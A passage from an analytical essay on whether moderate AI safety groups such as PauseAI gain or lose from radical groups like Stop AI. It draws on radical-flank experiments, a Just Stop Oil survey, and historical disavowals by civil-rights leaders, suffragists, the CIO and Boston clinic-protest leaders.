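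Whether the other side is free to make concessions also matters. *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) examined opposition to American hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019. When regulators had wide discretion over how to apply policy, the radical flank effect was stronger and the companies did worse, but when regulators had little, the effect reversed and the companies did better. The study concerns radical flanks in general, not groups that had agreed on their roles. Still, it fits the bargaining argument, since officials can't be pressured into concessions they have no power to make. Much of AI policy is still unwritten, so legislators have a lot of freedom, while agency staff applying existing rules have less.

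### Selma, ACT UP and David Brower

Supporters of coordination often appeal to history, and the best-known example is the American civil-rights movement. In February 1965, while Martin Luther King was in jail in Selma, Alabama, Malcolm X spoke there at the invitation of young activists. Coretta Scott King later recalled him telling her that he had not come to make her husband's work harder, and that if white people understood the alternative, they might be more willing to listen to King.

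Malcolm X understood the part he was playing and told King's wife about it, but he was describing his own intention rather than an agreement with King. King hadn't asked him to come and couldn't offer officials an end to Malcolm X's speeches in return for voting rights. Any pressure Malcolm X added worked because officials could see that refusing King might strengthen someone they liked less. Gunmen killed Malcolm X less than three weeks after the visit, so we can't know how the two men would have dealt with each other if such visits had become regular.

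ACT UP, the AIDS activist group founded in New York in 1987, came much closer to real coordination. In October 1988 its members besieged the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Members of its Treatment and Data Committee taught themselves how drug trials worked and argued about trial design with government scientists, and some of them also joined the protests. Officials who met the committee knew it belonged to the group that staged those protests.

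ACT UP did not need deniability because it was willing to defend its civil disobedience in public. Having both wings still caused division, because some members came to distrust colleagues who spent their time with officials, and in 1992 leading members of the committee left to found the Treatment Action Group. For AI safety groups this is a more honest model than a secret pact, but PauseAI and PauseAI US could not follow it without dropping their rules against breaking the law. Stop AI could follow it if it had members whom company engineers would take seriously and a demand short of a permanent ban.

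Greenpeace has also tried to both confront companies and cooperate with them, but Baron and colleagues doubt that this works better than leaving the two jobs to separate groups. They cite a 2014 survey, drawn from a panel of 3,200 firms, in which businesses rated Greenpeace above the median for influence and near the median for credibility. The Rainforest Action Network also had median credibility, but its aggressive campaigns put it in a category called "The Uninvited". So a group can do some of both and still have companies talk to it, although the most trusted groups, such as the Environmental Defense Fund, were those known for cooperating.

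After the Sierra Club fired Brower in 1969, he created Friends of the Earth "in his own radical image" (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Russell Train, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency under President Nixon, is supposed to have thanked God for Brower because "he makes it so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable", a remark that Earth Island Institute's *David Brower* describes as one of Brower's favourites about himself. By 1995 more militant people had made Brower look moderate. In Bill Stall's interview *David Brower*, he said he wished Earth First!, a group known for sabotage, were unnecessary, but he also said it had allowed other organisations to "sound a little bolder".

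Train and Brower both thought radicals had helped, but neither offered evidence beyond his own impression, and Train's joke suited an official who wanted to seem sensible. The contrast also seems to have worked without anyone arranging it. The Sierra Club's board fired Brower because it found his leadership contentious and full of problems, which is strong evidence that the two sides were not working together.

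A commenter on the PauseAI dispute who had interviewed Elmore said that watching her go further in judging people's character made it easier for him and others to move in the same direction. Another commenter asked whether anyone had written a convincing argument that her approach shifts public opinion, and doubted that harsh moral condemnation had worked well for animal advocates. Nobody in that exchange offered more than impressions.

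These cases are better evidence for having both moderate and radical groups in a movement than for an agreement between them. Any contribution Malcolm X and Brower made came without a pact, and ACT UP didn't need a secret one. Supporters of a hidden agreement would have to show that the extra control is worth more than what the groups would lose if people found out.

### What exposure would cost

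PETA's experience gives some idea of how even a suspected link to radicals can harm a group. According to Baron and colleagues, critics such as the Center for Consumer Freedom have suggested at congressional hearings that PETA supported a periodical affiliated with the Animal Liberation Front, a network that attacks property. They also said that PETA had paid legal fees for a bomber linked to the network. PETA calls itself a legal activist organisation, but its website also said that it tries not to condemn "any efforts on behalf of animals in which no one is harmed", which gave its critics another statement to use against it. The controversy didn't end PETA's access to companies, since in 2010 Burger King was still promising "open-dialogue" with it. But PETA has decades of fame, and companies want its advice on how to avoid becoming its next target. AI safety groups are newer and depend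 more on officials who are still deciding whether to trust them.

An agreement also has to stay secret for much longer than it takes to win a deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that coordination brings a moderate group a benefit of 5 and exposure would do it 50 in harm. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone reveals the agreement, the expected harm is about 4.9 after two years and 7.1 after three. The group could then expect to gain only if exposure stopped being harmful within two years, and old messages and resentful former members can surface long after that. Both of Stop AI's founders have left the group, so anyone who had made a private arrangement with either of them would now be relying on a former member's discretion.

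Exposure would also make people reinterpret what the moderates had said before. If PauseAI US turned out to have a secret agreement with Stop AI, its earlier split from Stop AI's founders would look like a cover story. Critics who had distinguished between the two groups, as Weiss-Blatt did, would have been misled and would be unlikely to do so again. Yudkowsky's point about leaders who disclaim violence while keeping its benefits would apply to the whole movement. Groups that knew nothing about the deal would have to explain themselves too, as would researchers who had only signed a letter.

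Radical leaders would also lose some of their followers' trust. People who risked arrest because they believed in a ban would discover that their leaders had been willing to end the blockade in exchange for a published safety report. Some of them might organize the next blockade without leaders, so that no one could make deals on its behalf.

Bargaining models leave out a further danger. Suppose a moderate group had had a secret understanding with Stop AI's leaders before Kirchner disappeared. Its staff might have been among the first to hear that he had allegedly renounced nonviolence, which the police and OpenAI would have needed to know at once. But a warning would have raised questions about how they knew, and investigators would have wanted to see their messages. The group would have had a strong reason to wait, even though a delay could have led to someone's death.

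## Does the public tell moderates and radicals apart?

Tacit tolerance makes sense if people who dislike a blockade don't hold it against another group that shares the blockaders' cause. Researchers have tested this by having people read about a moderate group and a radical one and then rate both. The moderates usually gained a little support, and the radicals lost a lot. But the participants had just read which group did what. These studies don't measure how many people have only a half-remembered headline to go on, such as one about an attack on an AI executive's home.

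### What readers think of moderates after reading about radicals

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants first read about a group with randomly varied tactics and demands, then all read the same description of a second, moderate group. Any consistent difference in how they rated the second group therefore came from what they had read about the first.

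In the first experiment, 1,116 participants read about two animal rights groups. Some read that the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that it blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices and doused streets and delivery trucks with animal blood and entrails, and that some of its activists advocated violence. The second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, held demonstrations with singing and speeches. Support for this moderate group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among participants who read about the radical tactics and 5.01 among those who read about the peaceful ones.

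For the second experiment, on climate change, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 1,656 people. This time the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group was 73.2 out of 100 after the radical version and 69.3 after the peaceful one. After the radical version, people also said they were more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions, by about four points.

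Both gains in support are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). The radicals lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 3.94 to 2.99 when its tactics were radical, about four times the moderates' gain. Simpson and colleagues found no harm to the wider cause on measures such as willingness to eat less meat or support for climate policies.

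Simpson and colleagues also varied the first group's demands. One version of the climate group wanted to phase out fossil fuels from cars and buildings over 15 years, and another wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. This made no detectable difference to opinion of the moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand made people identify with the moderates somewhat more but didn't significantly raise support. The researchers suspect that outsiders trust a group's actions more than its mission statement.

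This counts against the hope that PauseAI's demand for a pause makes groups with milder demands look reasonable. The evidence is not decisive, because the researchers measured support for organisations, whereas campaigners who talk about widening public debate mostly care about which policies people will consider.

Stop AI is radical in both its tactics and its demands, and radical tactics helped moderates less in the experiments when the demands were radical too. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when the radicals' demand was mild, and by 0.05 when they wanted to end all use of animals for food. In the climate experiment, the gains were 5.1 points with a mild demand and 2.6 with a radical one. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this may be chance. If it isn't, moderates gain less from Stop AI than they would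 from a group that blocked doors but made modest demands.

Simpson and colleagues explain the gain as a contrast effect. People who had read about radical tactics rated the moderates' tactics as less radical, identified with the moderates more and supported them more. The researchers measured these steps but didn't vary them separately, so people may partly have identified with the group because they already supported it. The radicals' tactics also had a negative effect on support for the moderate group once the researchers accounted for how popular participants thought it was. The gains outweighed this effect, but it suggests some people blamed the moderates a little for what the radicals did.

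### Where the gain is less certain

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) ran two similar experiments, reported in *The Radical Flank*, before Simpson and colleagues published theirs. Participants read an invented newspaper article about two groups in one movement. Depending on the version, both groups were peaceful, both were violent, or only the smaller one was violent.

In the first experiment, 485 people in the UK read about protests against a university that had cut back on sustainable catering. In the violent version, a group called SuperGreens harassed people verbally and physically, and a security guard was hurt at its demonstration. Support for the peaceful group, PlanetVeg, averaged 4.12 out of 7 in that version and 3.36 when both groups were peaceful. The difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect Simpson and colleagues found.

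Participants also rated PlanetVeg as slightly more extreme when SuperGreens was violent, although PlanetVeg's description was word for word the same. This doesn't fit the explanation that moderates gain because they seem less radical. People apparently attributed a little of the violence to PlanetVeg and still liked it better than they would have otherwise.

The second experiment gave 455 Americans an article about opposition to fracking in Uintah County. In one version, members of Stop Fracking rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed equipment, while Green Uintah protested peacefully. Average support for Green Uintah was 3.83 when Stop Fracking was violent and 3.56 when it wasn't, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, which was too small to rule out chance. The violence raised support for Green Uintah by about half a point among participants with strong environmental sympathies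 and made no difference among those with little sympathy. However, the test of whether these two kinds of participant responded differently was inconclusive.

The second result does not contradict Simpson and colleagues, because an experiment with about 150 people reading each version would detect an effect as small as theirs less than a quarter of the time. The two teams independently found much the same thing, but the size of the gain remains very uncertain.

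Readers of the fracking article also learned that the two groups had once been a single movement and had split over tactics, as the founders of Stop AI did with Elmore. The catering article mentioned no such history, and Dasch and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the different results. A reader could take a split to mean that the moderates had rejected violence, or that the two groups were much the same people. Nobody can tell whether the split mattered, because the experiments also differed in country, issue and recruitment. PauseAI US relied on its own split when it answered questions about Kirchner, but the fracking experiment gives no reason to think that such a history impresses the general public.

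Tactics milder than riots and stone-throwing also don't seem to reduce support for the wider movement. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, of 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in the UK. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists blockading and spray-painting property. The harsher protests put people off the activists themselves, but the researchers found no evidence that they reduced support for the climate movement. Of the experiments discussed here, these test the tactics closest to Stop AI's, although its members chain doors shut and don't deface them.

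### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

In November 2022 Social Change Lab, a London organisation that researches protest, tested the idea on real groups. It studied whether a campaign by Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, changed public opinion of Friends of the Earth, an established charity that uses petitions and legal challenges. Social Change Lab knew in advance that Just Stop Oil would spend a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above the traffic. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the campaign and reached 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November, after it had ended.

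The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and the share who supported its goals rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent. These figures prove little on their own, because the UN climate conference COP27 took place at the same time and put climate change in the news. Support for climate policies also rose, which Social Change Lab attributes mostly to the conference.

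Changes in individuals are better evidence. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil between the two surveys also tended to support Friends of the Earth more. *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, which appears to be the questionnaire, measured awareness in four steps from "nothing at all" to "a great deal". Each step up was associated with a 0.09-point increase in support on a seven-point scale.

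By that estimate, the increase in average awareness of Just Stop Oil, about 0.2 of a step, would raise average support for Friends of the Earth by about 0.02 points, but support actually rose by about 0.06. Roughly two-thirds of the rise was therefore unrelated to how much more people had heard about Just Stop Oil, and may well be due to the conference. However, people who had already heard a great deal about the group couldn't report hearing more, so the survey may have missed some of the blockade's effect.

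Someone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both the blockade and the conference, and the conference might have warmed them to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that if general interest in the climate were responsible, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have gone with greater support for climate policies, and it did not. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't rule out that people who had become fonder of Friends of the Earth paid more attention to climate protests.

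The extra support didn't obviously help Friends of the Earth, since people who were more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more willing to sign one of the charity's petitions, donate or attend an event. Social Change Lab did find a change in willingness to act around Just Stop Oil's earlier April 2022 campaign, which targeted oil depots instead of motorists. That campaign may be the better comparison for Stop AI, which blocks the offices of the companies it opposes.

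The survey also showed signs of polarisation. Knowing more about Just Stop Oil tended to go with less support for climate policies among people who initially identified little with Friends of the Earth, and with more support among those who identified with it strongly. Social Change Lab calls this trend tentative, and it was not significant when the analysis looked at changes between the two surveys. Together with the fracking experiment, it suggests that moderates may gain mostly from people who already like the cause, who are not the audience a group needs when lobbying a sceptical legislator.

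James Ozden, the founder of Social Change Lab, told the environmental news site Grist that the result was "like a good-cop, bad-cop approach". He was describing how the public reacted, and the survey isn't evidence that the two groups had agreed on their roles.

It is unclear whether Friends of the Earth said anything for or against the blockade at the time. *Protest and non-violent action* (2018), its general policy, forbids its local groups to organise, promote or join unlawful activity, but allows the charity to publicly support other people's direct action if it is peaceful and fits the charity's objectives. The policy also rules out support for any action meant to cause fear or humiliation. So the charity could have defended the protesters without breaking its rules. Its sister organisation Friends of the Earth Ireland later expressed solidarity with two of the protest group's jailed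 activists in *Statement from Friends of the Earth*, but that doesn't show what the British public had heard in November 2022. The survey supports tacit tolerance if people had heard no condemnation from the charity, but it fits disavowal just as well if they had.

### How much confusion can moderates afford?

In all these studies, people who can tell the groups apart usually like the moderates a little more because of the radicals. People who can't tell them apart presumably like the moderates less, so the average effect depends on how many people can tell the difference.

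Suppose that hearing about the radicals raises a moderate group's rating by 4 points out of 100 among people who can tell the two apart, which is close to the result of Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment. Suppose it lowers the rating by 10 points, an invented figure, among people who confuse them. If s is the share who confuse them, the average change is

4(1 − s) − 10s = 4 − 14s.

This is zero when s is 4/14, or about 29 per cent. The moderates gain from the radicals if a smaller share of the public confuses the two groups, and lose if a larger share does.

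The experiments provide a rough check on the invented figure for the moderates' loss. If someone who confuses the two groups judges the moderates as harshly as participants judged the radicals, the moderates lose as much support from that person as the radicals lost by using radical tactics.

| Experiment | Moderates' gain (seven-point scale) | Radicals' loss (seven-point scale) | Share of confused people at which the moderates break even |
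|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 0.24 | 0.95 | 20% |
| Dasch and colleagues, university catering | 0.76 | 1.50 | 34% |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 0.27 (may be chance) | 1.63 | 14% |

Radical allies start to cost a moderate group support once somewhere between about one person in seven and one in three confuses the two. The assumption behind this estimate is probably too pessimistic for groups that block doors, because the radicals in these experiments were violent or advocated violence and so stood to lose more support. But a milder radical group might also provide less contrast with the moderates.

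A disavowal should reduce confusion, but it also introduces the radicals to people who had never heard of them. If n is the share of the public that knows about the radicals, the average change across the public is n(4 − 14s), because people who don't know about them aren't affected. The numbers below are invented.

| What the moderates do | Public that knows of the radicals (n) | Share of those who confuse the groups (s) | Average change in the moderates' rating |
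|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 20% | 50% | −0.6 |
| Disavow, with little press coverage | 20% | 20% | +0.2 |
| Disavow, and many people hear and understand | 60% | 20% | +0.7 |
| Disavow, and many people hear but few take it in | 60% | 40% | −1.0 |

In the last row, the disavowal reduced the share of confused people from 50 to 40 per cent but still left the moderates worse off than silence, because three times as many people knew about the radicals. Publicity helps the moderates only if confusion ends up below the break-even share. A disavowal that corrects most people's mistake can therefore help them even with heavy coverage, but they are better off if the press ignores a muddled one.

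The risk also depends on how well known the radicals already are. By the end of the M25 campaign, 92 per cent of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. That figure is probably too high, since the first survey had mentioned the group to them, but a statement from Friends of the Earth could hardly have introduced Just Stop Oil to many people. A moderate group that denounces a few dozen unknown blockaders could make them known to many more people.

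The arithmetic leaves out some possible effects. A disavowal might change what people think of the moderates even if they never confused them with the radicals. They might admire the group for its principles, or wonder why it felt the need to deny a connection. Sympathisers might resent an attack on an ally, although the fracking experiment suggests this is less of a risk when the ally is violent. Sympathisers there rated a violent group lower when a peaceful group appeared beside it, and the drop was about twice as large as among people with little sympathy for the cause. It is unclear whether they would also accept criticism of a peaceful sit-in.

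### Pause AI and Stop AI

Goldman introduced PauseAI and Stop AI to readers of *Fortune* as "two anti-AI groups with similar names". To someone with no interest in the subject, "pause" and "stop" mean nearly the same thing. The names do distinguish a temporary halt from a permanent ban, but that is a difference in demands, which had little effect on support for moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. The names don't indicate that PauseAI obeys the law while Stop AI blocks doors.

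Names may matter less when people have a description to go with them. When the radicals in the animal rights experiment had a mild demand, they were called Americans Against Animal Cruelty, and the moderate group was called People Against Cruelty to Animals. The moderates still gained from the contrast, and by more than when the radicals were called No Animals for Food. The radicals' demand changed along with their name, so it's unclear which made the difference. But the experiment shows that people can keep similar names apart when they have just read what each group does and answered questions to check that they understood.

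Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast more likely. They think that with more time in between, people might let their impression of the radicals affect their opinion of the moderates. Outside an experiment, people rarely learn about moderate and radical AI safety groups at the same time. A voter might read about the attack on Altman's home in April and first meet a PauseAI volunteer in September, vaguely remembering that some group with "AI" in its name was involved.

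Dasch and colleagues' experiments also tended to exclude confused people. They removed participants who failed questions about the article or clicked through carelessly, keeping 485 of 535 in one study and 455 of 535 in the other. This is normal practice and improves the measurement of how attentive readers react. But someone who had mixed up the two groups was likely to fail those questions, and those are the people a moderate group worries about. Social Change Lab's survey had a similar limitation. Before asking respondents what they thought of each group, it told them that Just Stop Oil blocks roads and that Friends of the Earth is a charity that uses petitions. Social Change Lab accepts that showing people the two groups back to back may have exaggerated the difference.

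Most people would learn about the groups from the news, and reporters can confuse them too. Goldman correctly described PauseAI US as a separate organisation, but later in the same article called its director "Pause AI's Elmore". Confusion with PauseAI US may therefore be a bigger risk for PauseAI than confusion with Stop AI, which Goldman kept distinct throughout.

How journalists describe activists may also matter. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) found that media framing and activists' tactics were both associated with how people judged climate activism, and that those judgements were associated with costly support for climate action. These associations don't establish that the coverage changed anyone's mind. Still, researchers in the other experiments wrote clear descriptions of the activists, and newspapers don't always do that.

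Climate campaigners also have advantages that AI safety groups lack. Friends of the Earth had been well known for decades before Just Stop Oil existed, whereas Meindertsma founded PauseAI only a year before Stop AI began. Social Change Lab thinks the positive effect may be strongest in large movements like the climate movement, where the public can more easily see which groups are radical. So the small gains in these studies are probably the most public support PauseAI could expect to gain from Stop AI, and it could easily gain less or lose support.

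### Disavowal itself

The moderate groups in Simpson and colleagues' experiments gained support without ever mentioning the radicals, so the results most directly favor tacit tolerance. Supporters of disavowal can reply that these participants already knew who had done what, so a disavowal would have told them little.

Simpson and colleagues expect that moderates who openly dissociated themselves from radicals would gain more, because the contrast would be stronger. They also expect opponents to persuade the public that the groups are really one, which could shrink the gain or turn it into a loss. Commentators did roughly this after the attack on Altman's home, when they blamed the whole movement. Simpson and colleagues did not test this contest between moderates and their opponents, but call it an important next step for research.

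Dasch and colleagues report that social scientists disagree about whether radicals help moderates more when the two groups keep their actions separate or when they interact closely. They call for experiments that compare moderates who have distanced themselves from radicals with moderates who cooperate with them. Every version of their own fracking article mentioned a split, so they couldn't measure its effect.

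None of these studies varied whether the moderates condemned, ignored or defended the radicals, and none was about AI. They therefore don't directly test the central claim for public disavowal, that it protects a moderate group's reputation. They also don't measure s for any pair of real organisations. A pollster could measure it cheaply by asking people, without any introduction, which group blocked OpenAI's doors and counting how many say PauseAI.

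## What happened when earlier movements disowned their radicals

Researchers have not yet tested what happens when moderates condemn their radical allies, but there are historical examples. American civil-rights leaders, British suffrage campaigners, a federation of trade unions and opponents of abortion all publicly separated themselves from radicals in their own movements. Most kept their standing with the officials and donors they cared about. The radicals seldom became less radical as a result, and the unions probably lost more from the split than they gained.

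### Civil-rights leaders and Black Power

Stokely Carmichael, the new chairman of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), made "Black Power" a national slogan in June 1966. SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), which had run many of the sit-ins and Freedom Rides earlier in the decade, now wanted Black Americans to build their own political and economic power. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the National Urban League, which worked mainly through courts, legislators and employers, took the slogan to mean separatism.

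The radicals were already attacking the moderates. Time's *Civil Rights* (1966) reported that militants in SNCC and CORE called the older leaders "Uncle Toms" and that SNCC considered the NAACP reactionary. In October the moderates confirmed they were working on a reply. An Associated Press report in the Michigan Daily (1966), a student newspaper, quoted the union leader A. Philip Randolph calling Black Power "a menace to racial peace and prosperity" and cited a poll in which 77 per cent of white Americans thought the slogan had hurt the cause.

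On 14 October Randolph and six other Black leaders, including Roy Wilkins of the NAACP and Whitney Young of the Urban League, published their statement, "Crisis and Commitment", as an advertisement in the *New York Times*. The statement rejected violence and vigilantism and reaffirmed the goal of integration.

Martin Luther King joined the talks but did not sign the moderates' statement. In July his organisation had published an advertisement headed "It Is Not Enough to Condemn Black Power". Newspapers reported in October that he had endorsed the statement anyway. By most accounts he accepted its principles but did not want to help exclude anyone from the movement.

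King did condemn particular acts and positions. During the Detroit riot of July 1967, he joined Randolph, Wilkins and Young in *Rights Leaders' Appeal* (1967), which asked for an end to the violence. Later that year, Jewish leaders wrote to him about an anti-Israel declaration by a Chicago convention where he had given the opening speech. He repudiated the declaration and called anti-Semitism immoral, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Dr. King Repudiates Anti-Semitic, Anti-Israel Black Power Stand*. A moderate AI safety group could likewise publicly reject a blockade that endangers people without denouncing Stop AI as a whole.

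The moderates' statement quickly won the endorsement of the National Community Relations Advisory Council, which represented nine national Jewish organisations and 79 local councils, as JTA's *NCRAC Endorses Stand of Negro Leaders Opposing Black Power Cry* reported. The council also wanted much faster progress towards equality, so it did not treat the quarrel as an excuse to do less.

The NAACP tried to raise money by disavowing Black Power. In a fundraising letter three days after the advertisement, it told supporters that Black Power had to mean separatism and that the association would "have none of this" (NAACP, 1966). It accepted the right of self-defence but opposed armed retaliation, partly because retaliation would give the police a pretext to crack down on protest. The NAACP did not name SNCC or CORE in the letter, so it made its position clear without attacking a rival. It is unclear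 how much the letter raised.

### What Haines's figures can show

Haines's study of donations is the best-known evidence that moderates gained financially from the radicals. He traced the money that seven organisations, ranging from the moderate Urban League to the radical SNCC, received from outside sources such as churches, unions, foundations and government. According to the political scientist Mary Nell Morgan's summary in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990), the moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957 onwards, while that of SNCC and CORE fell after 1965.

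The moderates' income had therefore been rising for nine years before they published the advertisement "Crisis and Commitment", so it can't explain most of the trend. The radicals' losses also began too early for the advertisement to have caused them. In November 1966, SNCC told its readers that the growing pressure on it had started after it came out against the Vietnam War that January (SNCC 1966). SNCC had reasons to prefer this explanation, which made it look like a victim of the government. But donors who supported the war would have had a reason to leave regardless of what Wilkins and Young said.

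Morgan also noticed that Haines relied on the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers as the frightening alternative that made moderates acceptable, but his financial data included neither group. One scholar quoted on the publisher's page for Haines's *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* wrote that the book proves the benefit of radicalism "beyond a doubt", which is far too strong a claim for a study with so much missing data.

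Moderates could also raise money by moving towards protest. Time's *Races*, a 1967 cover story about Young, reports that some of the Urban League's directors bitterly opposed his decision to back the 1963 March on Washington because they feared losing business support. He went ahead, and contributions "rose dramatically". By 1967 the League had a budget of $3.5 million and ran projects worth another $20 million with foundation and government money.

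Young and his colleagues admitted that the radicals helped them, telling Time that white audiences became more receptive with every incendiary statement from Black Power's supporters. Their own demands grew as well. When Young first proposed spending $145 billion over ten years on Black Americans' welfare, people considered it utopian, but in the summer of 1967 Vice President Hubert Humphrey was calling for something similar. Riots also broke out in more than a hundred cities that summer, so officials were reacting to violence, which was far more frightening than the Black Power slogan.

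Some large donors probably preferred the moderates for the work they did. The Rockefeller Archive Center found that the Ford Foundation's largest civil-rights grants in the late 1960s went to the Urban League and the NAACP. The foundation favoured established organisations in education and law, and one of its officers called its preferred approach "rational". It would probably have chosen the NAACP over SNCC even without the advertisement, although the advertisement may have reassured its trustees.

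Haines also counted laws as benefits, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The moderates won all the main laws on his list before they disowned Black Power. The next major civil-rights act became law in April 1968, a week after King's murder, and it would be hard to credit that to the newspaper advertisement in which the moderates disowned Black Power.

The advertisement did not restrain the radicals. SNCC voted in December 1966 to exclude its white members, and in 1969 dropped "Nonviolent" from its name. CORE also turned away from its interracial origins. Both groups had started in that direction before October 1966, so the moderates probably didn't push them there either. New York police said in June 1967 that they had uncovered a plot by another group, the Revolutionary Action Movement, to murder Young and other leaders, but nothing connects the alleged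 plot to the advertisement.

Like the moderate civil rights groups of 1966, AI safety groups depend on outside donors who care about respectability, but the two cases differ in most other ways. The NAACP and SNCC were already famous, and they disagreed about what they wanted for Black Americans as well as how to get it. Millions of people had a direct stake in their dispute, which took place during a period of urban riots.

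### Suffragists and suffragettes

Britain's campaign for women's votes is a closer match, because a law-abiding group and a law-breaking one wanted almost the same thing. Millicent Fawcett led the National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies (NUWSS), which had lobbied Parliament since 1897. Emmeline Pankhurst's Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU) began disrupting politicians' meetings in 1905, and its members were willing to go to prison for it.

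Fawcett sympathised with the militants at first. In 1906 she wrote that they had done more in twelve months to make the vote a practical question than her own side had in twelve years, and she hosted a banquet for women released from prison. Her attitude changed when WSPU members began to throw stones in 1908. By the end of 1909 the NUWSS had publicly condemned violence in political campaigns, though Fawcett still blamed the government for provoking it.

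NUWSS membership rose from about 13,000 in 1909 to more than 50,000 in 1914, so condemning the WSPU clearly didn't cripple the organization. It may even have helped, by giving women who wanted the vote but disliked window-breaking an obvious group to join. But the WSPU's protests were also making suffrage front-page news, and the NUWSS might have grown as fast if it had said nothing.

Disavowing militants did not protect the suffrage cause in Parliament. In May 1911, a bill to give some women the vote passed an early stage in the House of Commons by 167 votes. In March 1912, weeks after the WSPU smashed shop windows across London's West End, a similar bill lost by 14. Some MPs blamed the window-smashing. Irish members had a separate motive, fearing that a fight over suffrage would endanger their Home Rule bill. The NUWSS had been condemning such tactics for more than two years, but MPs who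 wanted an excuse to vote no could still cite the window-smashing.

The WSPU went on to commit arson and bombings in 1913 and 1914, and stopped only when war broke out. The force-feeding of prisoners and the repeated failure of suffrage bills were more pressing grievances for its members than Fawcett's criticism. Parliament gave the vote to many women over 30 in 1918, more than three years after the militants had stopped their attacks. Historians still argue over whether fear that the attacks would resume made any difference.

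PauseAI's relationship with Stop AI looks a lot like the early years of this split, including the shared members and the quarrel over breaking the law. One difference is that AI safety campaigners who chain doors shut have no separate name. In Britain, the *Daily Mail* coined "suffragette" in 1906 to mock the militants, who adopted it. Newspaper readers then had a separate word for the women who broke windows, which must have helped the NUWSS a little, though people still confuse suffragettes with suffragists.

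### The CIO expels eleven unions

In November 1949 the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), an American federation of trade unions, expelled the United Electrical Workers, one of its largest members, and a smaller union of farm-equipment workers. In 1950 it expelled nine more unions, saying they followed the Communist Party line. The eleven unions had roughly a million members in total.

The left-led unions that the CIO disowned were lawful, and radical mainly in their politics. The CIO's leaders were under outside pressure, because the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 denied the federal labour board's services to unions whose officers would not swear that they were not Communists. In 1948 several of the left-led unions also refused to support President Truman, whom the CIO backed for re-election.

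By expelling its Communist-led unions, the CIO removed an easy target for its enemies, and it stayed close to the Democratic Party. In 1955 it merged with the more conservative American Federation of Labor, which would have been harder if Communists had still led some of its unions. But it failed to get Congress to repeal the Taft-Hartley Act, which it wanted more than anything else from its political allies.

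The CIO also spent much effort fighting over workers who already belonged to a union. It set up a rival electrical union that competed with the expelled one at plant after plant, and the older union lost most of its members within about a decade. In 1950, a left-led local of mostly Black workers at the R.J. Reynolds tobacco plants in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, narrowly lost an election in which both CIO and AFL unions ran against it, and the plants stayed non-union.

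In *Left Out* (2003), Judith Stepan-Norris and Maurice Zeitlin argue that the expulsions damaged the whole labour movement, because the left-led unions had been more democratic and had won stronger contracts. They may be right, but other things also weakened the movement. The CIO's drive to organise the South, launched in 1946, had stalled before the expulsions, and Taft-Hartley made organising harder for every union.

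The expelled unions did not become violent. The West Coast dockworkers' union did well on its own for decades, and most of the others shrank or merged into larger unions. They had members, contracts and pension funds to look after, which a group like Stop AI does not have.

This case is most relevant to PauseAI's break with PauseAI US, since both involved law-abiding allies. PauseAI's letter was milder than what the CIO did because it spared ordinary members, but the same contest for members could follow if PauseAI built a competing organisation in the United States. The two groups would then spend donors' money recruiting each other's volunteers, of whom there are very few.

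### Boston after the clinic shootings

On 30 December 1994 John Salvi shot dead two receptionists, Shannon Lowney and Lee Ann Nichols, and wounded five other people at two abortion clinics in Brookline, next to Boston. Cardinal Bernard Law, the Catholic archbishop of Boston, condemned the killings and called for a moratorium on protests outside clinics.

Law was asking people who had done nothing illegal to pause their prayer vigils, so that nobody could mistake the vigils for support for violence. Some anti-abortion activists refused. Cardinal John O'Connor did not call for a similar pause in New York.

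Six Boston leaders, three from each side of the abortion dispute, then began meeting privately with mediators. They met for more than five years and described the talks in a joint 2001 *Boston Globe* article, *Talking with the Enemy*. None of them had changed her mind about abortion, but they said they had come to speak about each other less harshly.

They also provided a rare case in which a disavowal seems to have changed what a radical did. Donald Spitz, a Virginia activist who had defended the shootings, planned to come to Boston. Madeline McComish, one of the anti-abortion leaders, wrote to tell him that his views on violence contradicted everything her movement stood for and that he was not welcome in Massachusetts. Spitz and his allies objected, but he did not come. The letter didn't persuade him that he was wrong, but it made clear that he would have no hosts to help him find an audience.

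It is much harder to say whether the moratorium made clinics safer. The next murder at an American abortion clinic was in 1998. But Congress had made clinic blockades a federal crime in May 1994, and the police paid far more attention to threats after five killings in two years. Killings were also too rare for a three-year gap to mean much.

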